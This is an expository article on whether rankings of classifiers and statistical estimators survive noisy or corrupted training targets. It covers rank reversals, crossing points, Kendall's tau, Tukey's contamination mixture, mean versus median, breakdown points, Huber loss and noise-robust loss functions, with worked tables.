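# Robustness of model rankings to noisy or corrupted training targets

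## What it means to rank models trained on wrong targets

Machine-learning models learn from examples that pair an input with a training target. The target is what the model is trained to reproduce or maximise, such as a class label, a number, a preferred answer or a reward. People who compare models usually train them on the same examples, count their errors on fresh ones, and assume that the training targets were correct. In practice some targets are wrong, and the ranking of the models may depend on how many are wrong and in what way. A ranking is robust to noisy or corrupted training targets to the degree that it stays the same when some of the targets are wrong.

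Suppose there are two methods, A and B, for training a model to classify photographs. When the training labels are correct, A misclassifies 10% of new photographs and B misclassifies 14%. When both are retrained with a fifth of the training labels wrong, A misclassifies 22% of the same new photographs and B misclassifies 18%, measured against correct labels. Someone whose training labels are about that bad should choose B, even though A did better in the first comparison.

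The second comparison required training again, because errors in the training data cannot affect a model that has already been trained. A and B are therefore learners, meaning whole training procedures, each with its model type, size, starting weights, loss function (the formula that scores mistakes during training) and settings. The settings are included because they can change how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, tested 22 classifiers on 15 tabular data sets. One of them was the FT Transformer, a neural network that applies the attention mechanism of language models to the columns of a table. With 30% of the training labels wrong, its accuracy fell by 0.8% under the best settings and by 2.22% on average over all the settings they tried.

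The clean ranking is the order of a set of learners by their performance on correct test data after training on correct targets. The corrupted-training ranking is their order on the same test data after training on partly wrong targets.

### Error curves and crossing points

The noise rate ε is the share of training targets that are wrong, and R_A(ε) is the test error of learner A after training at that rate. The error also depends on the random starting weights and on which targets happen to be wrong, so R_A(ε) is averaged over many repetitions. Plotting R_A(ε) against ε gives a curve for each learner, and each point requires at least one complete training run. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built image recognition training sets at ten noise rates from 0 to 80%, and their experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

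Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, compare learners by the shape of these curves. Their horizontal axis is Z = ln(1 + S) − ln(1 + N), where S counts the correctly labelled training examples and N the wrongly labelled ones; a thousand examples with a fifth of the labels wrong give Z ≈ 1.38. To the accuracy of each learner they fit an S-shaped function,

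f(Z) = m + (M − m) / (1 + b·exp(−c(Z − d))).

The learner's accuracy approaches m when nearly all labels are wrong and M when nearly all are right. The parameter c sets how steeply accuracy rises between them, while b and d shift the curve sideways. Someone who expects few errors can pick the learner with the highest M, but someone who expects many has to compare how early accuracy starts to rise, and a different learner may be best by that measure.

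A rank reversal occurs when R_A(0) < R_B(0) but R_A(ε) > R_B(ε), by more than chance would explain. The crossing point is the noise rate ε* at which R_A(ε*) = R_B(ε*) and above which B has the lower error. If the two curves for the photographs are straight lines, A's error grows by 0.6 points for each percentage point of noise and B's by 0.2, so they cross at ε* = 10%, where both misclassify 16%. The curves may not be straight, however, and they may cross more than once.

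Experiments have found such reversals. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, trained two classifiers on 32 data sets, once with the original labels and once after changing exactly 10% of the training labels at random. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which draws the boundary between classes using the few training examples closest to it. The other was C4.5, which grows a decision tree and then prunes branches that have little support in the data. With the original labels, the SVM averaged 82.24% accuracy and C4.5 averaged 81.28%. With 10% of the labels changed, the SVM averaged 78.50% and C4.5 averaged 80.37%. This fits how the two methods work, since a single wrong label near the boundary can move an SVM's boundary, whereas pruning tends to remove branches that fit only a few odd examples.

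A straight line between the two measured rates would put the crossing point at about 3.4%, though two points are weak evidence of the curve's shape. Although the averages reversed, the order held on many individual data sets, with the SVM ahead on 20 of the 32 before the change and on 16 after it. Sáez and his co-authors ran each method with one group of settings, so the reversal applies to those two particular learners and doesn't show how SVMs and decision trees compare in general.

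Even labels treated as "clean" may contain errors before the experimenter adds any. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong from the start, the point marked ε = 0 already has a 5% error rate.

### A small loss and a high rank

People often use "robust" to mean three different things: good performance at a given noise rate, measured by R_A(ε); a small loss relative to clean training, measured by L_A(ε) = R_A(ε) − R_A(0); and an unchanged place in the ranking. Checking the ranking requires the curves of at least two learners. A third invented learner, C, shows how much these three can differ.

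| Learner | Test error, correct labels | Test error, 20% wrong labels | Points lost | Place, correct labels | Place, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 22% | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 14% | 18% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 30% | 31% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

C is the worst choice in both conditions, even though it loses least. Wrong labels barely change its performance because it learned very little even from correct labels.

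Sáez and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes, so its accuracy is 50% at every noise rate. A common measure, the relative loss of accuracy, divides the drop in accuracy by the accuracy after clean training, which gives this classifier a perfect score of zero. They propose the equalized loss of accuracy instead, which divides the error at the given noise rate by the clean accuracy. This measure no longer rewards random guessing, but it can still rank a less accurate learner higher. A learner that falls from 95% to 80% accuracy gets 20/95 ≈ 0.21, while one that falls from 82% to 81% gets 19/82 ≈ 0.23, a worse score even though it is more accurate after training on noisy labels. Test error at a known noise rate is enough for choosing a learner at that rate.

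Loss and order do have an exact connection. If A leads after clean training, B overtakes it at rate ε only when

L_A(ε) − L_B(ε) > R_B(0) − R_A(0).

For the order to change, A's extra loss has to exceed its original lead. In the averages for the two classifiers, the SVM began 0.96 points ahead and lost 2.83 points more than C4.5, so the order changed. On one of the 32 data sets, which contains sonar signals, the SVM dropped by 0.69 points while C4.5 rose by 0.86. The SVM still finished ahead, at 85.94% against 73.36%, because it had started with a lead of 14.13 points.

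A ranking can therefore reverse only if the learners start with similar performance or the noise affects them very unequally. A report that one learner "degrades gracefully" doesn't show whether either condition holds.

### Kinds of wrong target

The noise rate only partly describes the noise, since the same number of errors can be distributed in different ways. For class labels, the standard tool is a table of probabilities T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j.

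Symmetric noise affects every example with equal probability and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With c classes, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and becomes any particular wrong label with probability ε/(c − 1). A clerk who occasionally hits the wrong key while entering loan records produces roughly this kind of noise. Some experimenters draw the new label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 50% then makes only 45% of the labels wrong, which is why Jiang and colleagues exclude the true class. Crossing points from experiments that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

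In asymmetric noise, the probability of an error depends on the true class, so some mistakes are more common than others. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that people are more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish. An office that checks current recipients of food aid more strictly than other people would also make asymmetric errors, because it would wrongly record "not receiving" more often than "receiving".

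With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the features of the individual example. A smudged 4 on a form, for instance, is more likely to be recorded as a 9 than a neatly written one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produce such errors deliberately by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As a photograph of a dog loses contrast, for example, the dog can come to resemble the silhouette of a black cat. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a more common experimental method, which uses each example's features to compute the probability that its label is flipped.

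Similar distinctions apply to numerical targets. Song and colleagues separate additive noise, which shifts the true value by a random amount unrelated to the input, from errors that depend on the input. For example, a thermometer's slight random jitter is additive noise, while a tendency to read too low only in hot weather is an input-dependent error.

Unlike all these other kinds of error, poisoning is deliberate. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. For example, a spammer who opens hundreds of mail accounts and marks his own advertisements as "not spam" is poisoning the filter that learns from those labels. Because an attacker can choose the most damaging examples, poisoning can do harm at a noise rate that would be harmless if the errors were accidental.

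A learner's curve R_A(ε) differs for each kind of noise. The noise level at which two learners' curves cross therefore depends on the learners, the data set and the kind of noise, and a figure such as "10%" means little unless all three are specified.

Wrong training targets differ from two related problems, wrong test labels and corrupted inputs. Wrong test labels distort the measurement of trained models but do not change the models themselves. Corrupted inputs, such as a blurred photograph or a mistyped age, may occur in training or in use, but the target can still be correct. The evasion attacks in NIST's classification are an example, because they alter the inputs of a model that has already been trained. Unusual examples can also be correctly labelled. A penguin labelled "bird" looks out of place among sparrows, but the label is right, and a learner that discards it along with mislabelled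 examples loses information.

### Where the wrong targets come from

Human annotators misread, disagree and get tired, and some questions are too hard even for experts. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) summarizes evidence that roughly 5% of labels in real-world data sets are incorrect, and lists the output of language models as a newer source of wrong labels. Labels can also go out of date. Mirylenka and her co-authors consider systems that learn a person's preferences, where a correct label can become wrong because the person has changed.

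In web scraping, a program rather than an annotator labels each picture, using the surrounding text or the search query that found it. When Jiang's group had people check 212,588 images from Google's image search, about 67,000 of them, a little under a third, had wrong labels. Many of these showed things outside the list of classes, which a table of confusions between listed classes cannot represent. The group was looking for mislabelled pictures and included some it had found by visual similarity, so the share is not an estimate for the web at large. It does show that a noise rate of a fifth is realistic.

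Wrong targets for language models can also come from faulty verifiers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a reward if a verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, accepts it. The reward is the training target. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier faults. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of right ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all answers, so it is not a noise rate in the sense of ε. For rewards, it is usually more informative to report two rates, the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and the share of wrong answers that it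 accepts.

### Measuring how much of an order survives

With two learners the order either holds or reverses. With more, some pairs may change places while others do not, and Kendall's tau puts the result in one number. Take every pair of learners. A pair is concordant if the same learner leads in both rankings and discordant if the lead changes hands. With n learners and no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

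Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and two unrelated orders give 0 on average.

The benchmark by Jackson and colleagues provides numbers for a worked example. The measure here is AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%. CatBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Robust-GBDT is a related method with a loss function designed for noisy labels. ResNet and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) are neural networks, and ResNet has shortcuts between its layers. The noise randomly flips labels between two classes.

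| Learner | AUC, no added noise | AUC, average of 10% and 20% noise | AUC, average of 30% and 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 83.95 | 81.92 | 78.77 |
| Robust-GBDT | 82.96 | 81.38 | 78.97 |
| FT Transformer | 82.44 | 81.08 | 80.98 |
| ResNet | 80.95 | 80.02 | 76.93 |
| MLP | 78.16 | 76.64 | 73.94 |

Five learners make ten pairs. All ten are concordant between no added noise and moderate noise, so τ = 1. At high noise, the FT Transformer passes both CatBoost and Robust-GBDT, and Robust-GBDT passes CatBoost. Three pairs are now discordant and seven concordant, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. ResNet loses fewer points than CatBoost (4.02 against 5.18) but still ranks below it because it started 3.00 points behind.

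The τ of 0.4 is less reliable than it looks. The FT Transformer could not run on two of the 15 data sets, so its averages cover different data from the others'. Excluding it leaves four learners, with one discordant pair out of six and τ ≈ 0.67. That pair, Robust-GBDT and CatBoost, differs by 0.20 points at high noise, and a statistical test would be needed to determine whether that gap exceeds chance. τ also depends on the measure, rising from 0.4 to 0.6 when all five learners in the same experiment are ranked by accuracy instead of AUC.

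Tau also gives every pair the same weight. With five learners, swapping the best two gives a τ of 0.8, and so does swapping the worst two, but only the first swap changes which learner anyone would pick. Tau doesn't measure the size of a lead either. At moderate noise τ was still 1, although CatBoost's lead over the FT Transformer had fallen from 1.51 points to 0.84.

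## Robust statistics: how a little contamination reverses the ranking of estimators

An estimator is the simplest kind of learner. It has no input features and reduces a list of target values, some of them possibly wrong, to a single number, such as an estimate of their centre or spread. A formula can often give its error at each level of contamination, which would otherwise take many training runs to measure. The level at which two estimators' error curves cross, reversing their ranking, can be surprisingly low.

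### Tukey's example

The standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation are two common estimators of spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre, and the mean absolute deviation is the average distance. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, recalls a dispute over them between the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher stressed that on exactly normal data the mean absolute deviation is only 88% efficient. Efficiency here is the ratio of the two estimators' variances in large samples, after rescaling so that both estimate the same quantity. The mean absolute deviation therefore needs about 114 observations to match the precision that the standard deviation gets from 100.

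In 1960 John Tukey asked what happens when a small share ε of the observations comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, give the formulas for this case. With σ² = 1 + 8ε, μ₄ = 3(1 + 80ε) and d = √(2/π)·(1 + 2ε), the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is

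[(μ₄/σ⁴ − 1)/4] / [σ²/d² − 1].

Values above 1 favour the mean deviation.

| Share from the wider normal | Relative efficiency of the mean deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.876 |
| 0.1% | 0.948 |
| 0.175% | 1.000 |
| 0.8% | 1.351 |
| 5% | 2.035 |
| 10% | 1.903 |
| 50% | 1.017 |

The ranking reverses when 0.175% of the observations are contaminated, which is fewer than two in a thousand. Tukey put the crossing at 0.8%, and Hampel reports that Peter Huber corrected it to 0.18%. The ranking reverses again at about 52%, because by then most of the data come from the wider normal distribution and the narrower one has become the contamination.

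The ranking reverses because the standard deviation squares the distances from the mean, so its precision depends on the average fourth power of those distances. The precision of the mean deviation depends only on their average square. Contamination of 0.175% raises the average square by 1.4% and the average fourth power by 14%.

Looking at the data would not reveal the contamination. About two thirds of the contaminating observations fall within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre, where they look like any others, and Tukey remarked that at such low rates nobody could in practice tell the mixture from a normal sample. Typical error rates are far above the rate at which the ranking reverses. Hampel collected figures from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5–10% of wrong values was typical.

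The crossing point also depends on sample size. In simulations with 0.8% contamination, Gerstenberger and Vogel found a relative efficiency of 1.33 for samples of 500, 1.04 for samples of ten and 1.00 for samples of five. Only about one in 25 samples of size five contains a contaminating observation, so the standard deviation is usually calculated from clean data.

### The mean against the median

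Tukey's mixture is a special case of the contamination model that Huber introduced in 1964,

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εG.

Each observation comes from the assumed distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution G with probability ε. The probability ε is like a noise rate, except that a draw from G may be close to the correct value by chance. G is usually unknown, and the value of ε at which the ranking reverses depends on G as much as on the learners.

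The mean and the median show this with very little algebra. Let F be a normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and let G be normal with the same centre and standard deviation k. The variance of a mean of n independent observations is the variance of one observation divided by n. One observation has variance (1 − ε)·1 + ε·k², so

n·Var(mean) = 1 + ε(k² − 1).

For the median, let f(0) be the density of the mixture at its centre, which measures how closely the observations crowd together there. In a large sample the share of observations below the true centre differs from one half by a random amount with standard deviation 1/(2√n). To make up a difference of size s, the median has to move by about s/f(0). Its standard deviation is therefore 1/(2√n·f(0)), and n times its variance is 1/(4f(0)²). The density of the mixture at zero is

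f(0) = [1 − ε(1 − 1/k)] / √(2π),

and substituting it gives

n·Var(median) = (π/2) / (1 − ε(1 − 1/k))².

The contaminating spread enters the formula for the mean as k², which grows without limit. It appears only as 1/k in the formula for the median, so even a very large k lowers the density at the centre by at most a fraction ε.

| ε | Mean, k = 3 | Median, k = 3 | Mean, k = 10 | Median, k = 10 |
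|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 | 5.95 | 1.72 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 10.90 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 | 20.80 | 2.34 |

The curves cross at ε ≈ 0.10 for k = 3 and at ε ≈ 0.006 for k = 10, so changing only the spread of the wrong values moves the crossing point by a factor of about seventeen. In a blog post on this model, Cook fixes the contamination at 1%, varies the spread, and finds that the median is more accurate than the mean once k exceeds about 8. He also points out that the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's on clean data, while the loss from using the mean on contaminated data has no upper limit.

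The mean is the best estimator for either of the two normal distributions alone but not for their mixture, a puzzle Cook also raises. This happens because nobody knows which observation came from which distribution. Someone who did know could weight each observation by the inverse of its variance. At k = 3 and ε = 10%, this would reduce n times the estimator's variance to 1.10, compared with 1.80 for both the mean and the median.

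Hampel uses ten real measurements from a comparison of two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normal data. Nine of the differences in extra sleep lie between 0.0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is [0.70, 2.46] for the mean and [0.8, 2.4] for the median. The median's interval is slightly narrower, although on normal data it should usually be wider. Dropping the two highest and two lowest values before averaging gives an interval of [0.87, 1.79], about half as long as the mean's, though a single sample of ten proves little.

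### Errors that all point the same way

The wrong values considered so far have been centred on the truth, so they added variance without shifting the estimate on average. One-sided errors also add bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

If G has mean a, the sample mean settles at εa instead of 0, and a can be anything. The median shifts most when all the contamination lies on one side, and Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the size of that shift as

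b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. At 10% contamination this is 0.14 standard deviations, however far out the wrong values are. Loh also shows that no estimator can have a smaller worst-case bias than the median, provided that adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate.

More data lowers the crossing point, because variance falls with n and bias does not. If every wrong value equals 10, the large-sample formulas give the mean and the median the same average squared error at ε ≈ 0.4% with 100 observations and at ε ≈ 0.07% with 10,000. Collecting more data of the same quality can therefore make the median more accurate than the mean where the mean was previously the better choice.

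### The influence function and the breakdown point

The influence function measures how far one additional value x moves an estimator T, per unit of contamination:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F)] / t,

where Δ_x puts all its probability on x. On standard normal data it is x for the mean and ±1.25 for the median, with the sign showing on which side x lies. For the standard deviation it is (x² − 1)/2, and for the mean deviation |x| − 0.80. After dividing by the quantity that each estimates, a value five standard deviations out moves the standard deviation by 12/n and the mean deviation by only 5.3/n. The standard deviation becomes the more sensitive of the two at about x = 2.

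The influence function also predicts how estimators rank. The average of IF(x)² over the data distribution equals n times the large-sample variance, so the estimator with the smaller average ranks higher. An estimator whose influence function keeps growing can have the smallest average on clean data and fall behind once a few distant values appear. The bias is approximately the contaminated fraction ε times the average influence of the wrong values. Loh's notes quote a rule of thumb that this approximation works well up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. For the median, that limit is 12.5% contamination, where the approximation gives a worst-case bias of 0.157 and the exact formula gives 0.180.

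The breakdown point is the smallest share of wrong values that can carry an estimate arbitrarily far away. Starting from a good sample X and adding a set Y of arbitrary values that makes up a share ε of the total,

ε* = inf { ε : sup_Y |T(X ∪ Y) − T(X)| = ∞ }.

The corrupted values can be anything, including values chosen by an adversary who sees the data. One such value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted observations that can do this, approaches 0 as the sample grows. The breakdown point is one half for the median and α for a mean that drops a share α of the observations at each end.

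If ε lies between the breakdown points of two estimators and the wrong values are extreme enough, the estimator with the higher breakdown point does better. At lower rates, the breakdown point doesn't determine which estimator is better. The standard deviation and the mean deviation both have a breakdown point of zero, but their ranking still reverses at 0.175% contamination.

### Huber's compromise

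The mean is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber's loss joins the two at a threshold c:

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and ρ(r) = c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c.

The slope of the Huber loss equals the residual r near zero and stays at ±c further out, so c limits the influence of any single observation. A very large c gives the mean and a very small c approaches the median. Statisticians often choose c = 1.345, which loses 5% of efficiency on normal data. The exponential loss used in boosting, by contrast, grows faster than the squared loss.

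For every ε there is a best threshold, in the sense that it minimises the largest variance that any symmetric contamination could cause. Loh gives the condition as

2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. The solution is c ≈ 1.95 for 1% contamination and c ≈ 1.14 for 10%. Working backwards, the usual 1.345 is the right choice for someone who expects about 5.8%. The following comparison assumes that the spread of the good data is known.

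| Estimator | Largest influence of one value | Breakdown point | n·Var, clean | n·Var, ε = 10%, k = 3 | n·Var, ε = 10%, worst symmetric G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.25 | 1/2 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1/2 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

With k = 3, Huber's estimator overtakes the mean at ε ≈ 0.9%, while the median does so only at 10%. Huber's estimator is less accurate than the mean on clean data, but by a smaller margin than the median, so it takes less contamination to put it ahead. The median can also overtake Huber's estimator, but if the wrong values are extremely spread out, this happens only at about 32% contamination.

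Two estimators that are equally efficient on clean data can perform differently on contaminated data. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, compare Huber's estimator with one of Tukey's, whose loss is constant beyond a threshold. Both are 95% efficient on normal data with the usual settings. When a fixed share of the observations lies far out on one side, Huber's estimator converges to a wrong value, as the median does, because every outlier still has influence c on the estimate. Tukey's converges to the right value because distant outliers have no influence on it. If the spread is known, the paper's condition for this is that slightly more than 53% of the observations are good.

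All these thresholds are multiples of the spread, but Klooster and Nielsen show that two standard robust estimates of spread, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, are themselves inconsistent under contamination. Their result for Tukey's estimator also requires outliers to be well separated from the good data, and wrong values are often closer than that.

### Wrong targets in regression

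A regression model predicts a number from an input, and its loss is a function of the residual r, the target minus the prediction. A small invented data set illustrates the three losses. The inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the true relation is y = 2x, and the recorded targets are 2.3, 3.8, 6.3, 7.8 and 10.1. Each learner fits a line through the origin, y = βx, and Huber's loss has c = 1. The closer β is to 2, the better the predictions on new data.

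| Training data | β, squared loss | β, Huber loss | β, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 2.009 | 2.009 | 2.020 |
| Last target entered as 1.01 | 1.183 | 1.833 | 1.950 |
| Last input entered as 50 | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.202 |

With the targets as recorded, squared loss and Huber loss give the same line, because no residual exceeds 1, and absolute loss gives a slightly worse one. We should expect the same order on average when the errors are normal, since absolute loss then has 1.57 times the variance of squared loss, the same ratio as the median to the mean. Misplacing the decimal point in one target reverses the ranking, so that squared loss gives by far the worst line and absolute loss the best.

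In the third row, where an input is wrong, absolute loss offers no protection. Since |y − βx| = |x|·|y/x − β|, the absolute-loss slope is a median of the ratios y/x, weighted by |x|. The example with the mistyped target had 5 of the 15 units of weight, too few to set the median against the other four examples. The example with the mistyped input has 50 of 60, more than half, so the slope equals its ratio regardless of the other examples.

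Hampel described the general rule that an example's influence on a fitted line is the product of a term for its residual and a term for its position among the inputs. Huber loss and absolute loss limit only the residual term. Loh (2023), in *Robust regression revisited*, deals with the position term by filtering examples by their inputs before applying a Huber regression.

The pair (50, 10.1) could also have come from a wrong target. The input 50 might be genuine, and someone might have misplaced the decimal point in a target of 101. The learner receives the same pair in both cases and fits the same bad line. Absolute loss therefore protects against wrong targets only when their inputs are ordinary.

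In classification, a wrong target cannot be an extreme value, because a label is always one class or another. In *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, Wang, Wang and Chen (2026) compared two linear classifiers on artificial data with one informative feature and 32 features of pure noise. One classifier reverses the sign of the inputs in one class, then uses the average of all the inputs as its direction. The other minimises a ramp loss, which is at most 1 per example however badly the model misclassifies it. They trained both on 8,192 examples, 100 times per setting, and measured how far each classifier's risk on clean test data exceeded the lowest achievable risk.

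With clean training data, the ramp classifier's excess risk was 29 times the averaging classifier's. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered this ratio to 20, so the averaging classifier was still well ahead. But when 5% of the training examples had all their noise features shifted by 40 standard deviations, the ratio fell to 0.37 for shifts in random directions and to 0.005 for shifts that followed the label. Flipping a label reverses the sign of an example's contribution to the average without enlarging it, while shifting the input makes the contribution far larger. The shifts that followed the label also behaved like one-sided contamination, in that the averaging classifier's excess risk stayed near 0.0085 as the sample grew from 2,000 to 32,768.

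### When to expect a reversal

On exactly normal data, no well-behaved estimator of the centre has a smaller large-sample variance than the mean. Every robust alternative therefore has a larger variance than the mean at ε = 0, and if it has a smaller one at some higher ε, the ranking must have reversed in between. In that sense, we should expect reversals between classical and robust estimators. Some methods for training neural networks on noisy labels also do slightly worse than standard training when the labels are clean.

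Gini's mean difference, the average distance between all pairs of observations, is still 98% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data. Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate that it becomes more efficient than the standard deviation at 0.031% contamination in Tukey's mixture, a lower level than the mean deviation requires.

The mean deviation's relative efficiency of 88% applies to normal data. When the correct data themselves contain more extreme values, the mean deviation may be more efficient than the standard deviation even without contamination. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, its relative efficiency is 125%. Contamination can therefore reverse the ranking only if the classical estimator was better on the clean data.

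These theorems do not give crossing points for neural networks. They mostly concern one or a few unknown quantities and samples large enough for the approximations to hold, and the exact figures depend on normal data. Bounding the influence of large residuals also helps only if wrong targets leave large residuals. A line cannot pass through five scattered points, so a bad target stands out from it. But a network with enough parameters can fit every training target, including the wrong ones. All the residuals are then zero, so squared, absolute and Huber loss are all at their minimum.

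## Why random label errors need not change the order of classifiers

Scoring trained classifiers on labels with symmetric noise makes them all look worse, but their order stays the same up to a very high noise rate. Training on wrong labels is more complicated and can change the order.

### Scoring finished classifiers on wrong labels

Take a classifier with true error R, a problem with K classes, and test labels with symmetric noise at rate ε. A correct prediction counts as an error if the label is wrong, which has probability ε. An incorrect prediction counts as correct only if the label happens to have changed into the predicted class, which has probability ε/(K − 1). The measured error is therefore

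(1 − R)·ε + R·(1 − ε/(K − 1)) = ε + R·(1 − εK/(K − 1)).

Measured error is a linear function of the true error R, with the same slope for every classifier. The slope is positive when ε < (K − 1)/K, so a lower true error then always means a lower measured error. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. At that rate, a label is equally likely to be any of the ten classes and carries no information. Above it, the order of the classifiers reverses.

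Suppose two classifiers have true errors of 10% and 12%, and 40% of the test labels in a ten-class problem are wrong. The measured errors are 45.6% and 46.7%. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.1, and chance variation in each measurement has grown. If the classifiers are scored on separate test items, a gap of two standard errors requires about 1,960 items per classifier when the labels are correct and about 16,100 when they are noisy, roughly eight times as many. If both are scored on the same items, noisy labels increase the number required by a factor of only 2 to 2.5, because items on which the classifiers agree don't affect the gap.

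Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, checked the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 36% symmetric noise. They measured a neural network's accuracy on clean and on noisy labels after each pass through the training data, and the pairs of accuracies lay almost exactly on the line the formula predicts.

They also proved that symmetric noise at a constant rate below the limit is the only kind that preserves the order for every set of classifiers and every data distribution. If the noise rate ε_x varies with the input x, but errors still fall evenly on the other classes, the measured error gains a term K/(K − 1)·Cov(g(x), ε_x), where g(x) is the probability that the classifier is right at x. A classifier that is especially good at smudged digits, where annotators make most of their mistakes, therefore gets a worse score than an equally accurate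 one that is especially good at neat digits.

Asymmetric noise can reverse the order of two classifiers even with unlimited test data. Suppose half of a group of patients are sick, and a random 40% of the sick are recorded as healthy, while all the healthy patients are recorded correctly. Classifier A labels 10% of the sick patients as healthy and makes no other mistakes, for a true error of 5%. Classifier B labels 8% of the healthy patients as sick and makes no other mistakes, for a true error of 4%. Measured against the records, A has an error of 21% and B has 24%, because some of the sick patients A labels as healthy are also recorded as healthy, so those mistakes count as correct.

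### What training adds

The formula applies when a classifier's predictions don't depend on which labels are wrong, but training on those labels creates that dependence. A learner that searched a fixed set of rules for the one with the fewest errors on an unlimited, symmetrically noisy sample would still find the same rule as with clean labels. If all learners worked like this, the rankings from clean and corrupted training would be identical. But real learners have finite samples, usually minimise a loss other than the number of errors, and may stop optimising far from the minimum.

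In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on samples of different sizes from two artificial two-class data sets, with 30% of the labels wrong in one class and 20% in the other. With a moderately large sample, the network fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, and classified about 75% of clean test examples correctly. Its error rate was therefore about the same as the proportion of wrong labels. As the sample grew, the network could no longer fit all the wrong labels. Its training accuracy fell towards 75% and its accuracy on clean test data rose towards 100%.

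At the same noise rate, a flexible learner could therefore rank below a more rigid one on a moderate sample and above it on a large one.

### Losses that add up to a constant

The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in a network's weights usually doesn't change the number. Most networks output a probability for each class, and training minimises a smooth loss calculated from these probabilities. This loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label.

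Write L_k for the loss of a prediction when the label is k, and let y be the true class. Under symmetric noise the expected loss is

(1 − ε)·L_y + ε/(K − 1) · (sum of L_k over the other classes).

Suppose the losses over all K classes add up to the same constant C for every prediction. The sum over the other classes is then C − L_y, and the expected loss becomes

εC/(K − 1) + L_y·(1 − εK/(K − 1)).

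The slope is the same as before, so noise below the limit does not change the order of models by average loss. A loss with this property is called symmetric. Zero-one loss, which counts errors, is symmetric with C = K − 1.

In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry compared common losses by whether their sum over all possible labels is constant. Absolute error meets this condition. It equals 2 − 2u, where u is the predicted probability of the label, so it adds up to 2K − 2 over K classes. The sums for squared error and cross-entropy depend on the prediction, and the cross-entropy sum grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero.

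In a hypothetical two-class problem, model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on every example. Model B gives it 0.7 on nine examples out of ten and 0.3 on the tenth, so it misclassifies 10% of them.

| Measure | A, correct labels | B, correct labels | A, 30% wrong labels | B, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 0% | 10% | 30% | 34% |
| Absolute error | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
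| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.39 | 0.64 |

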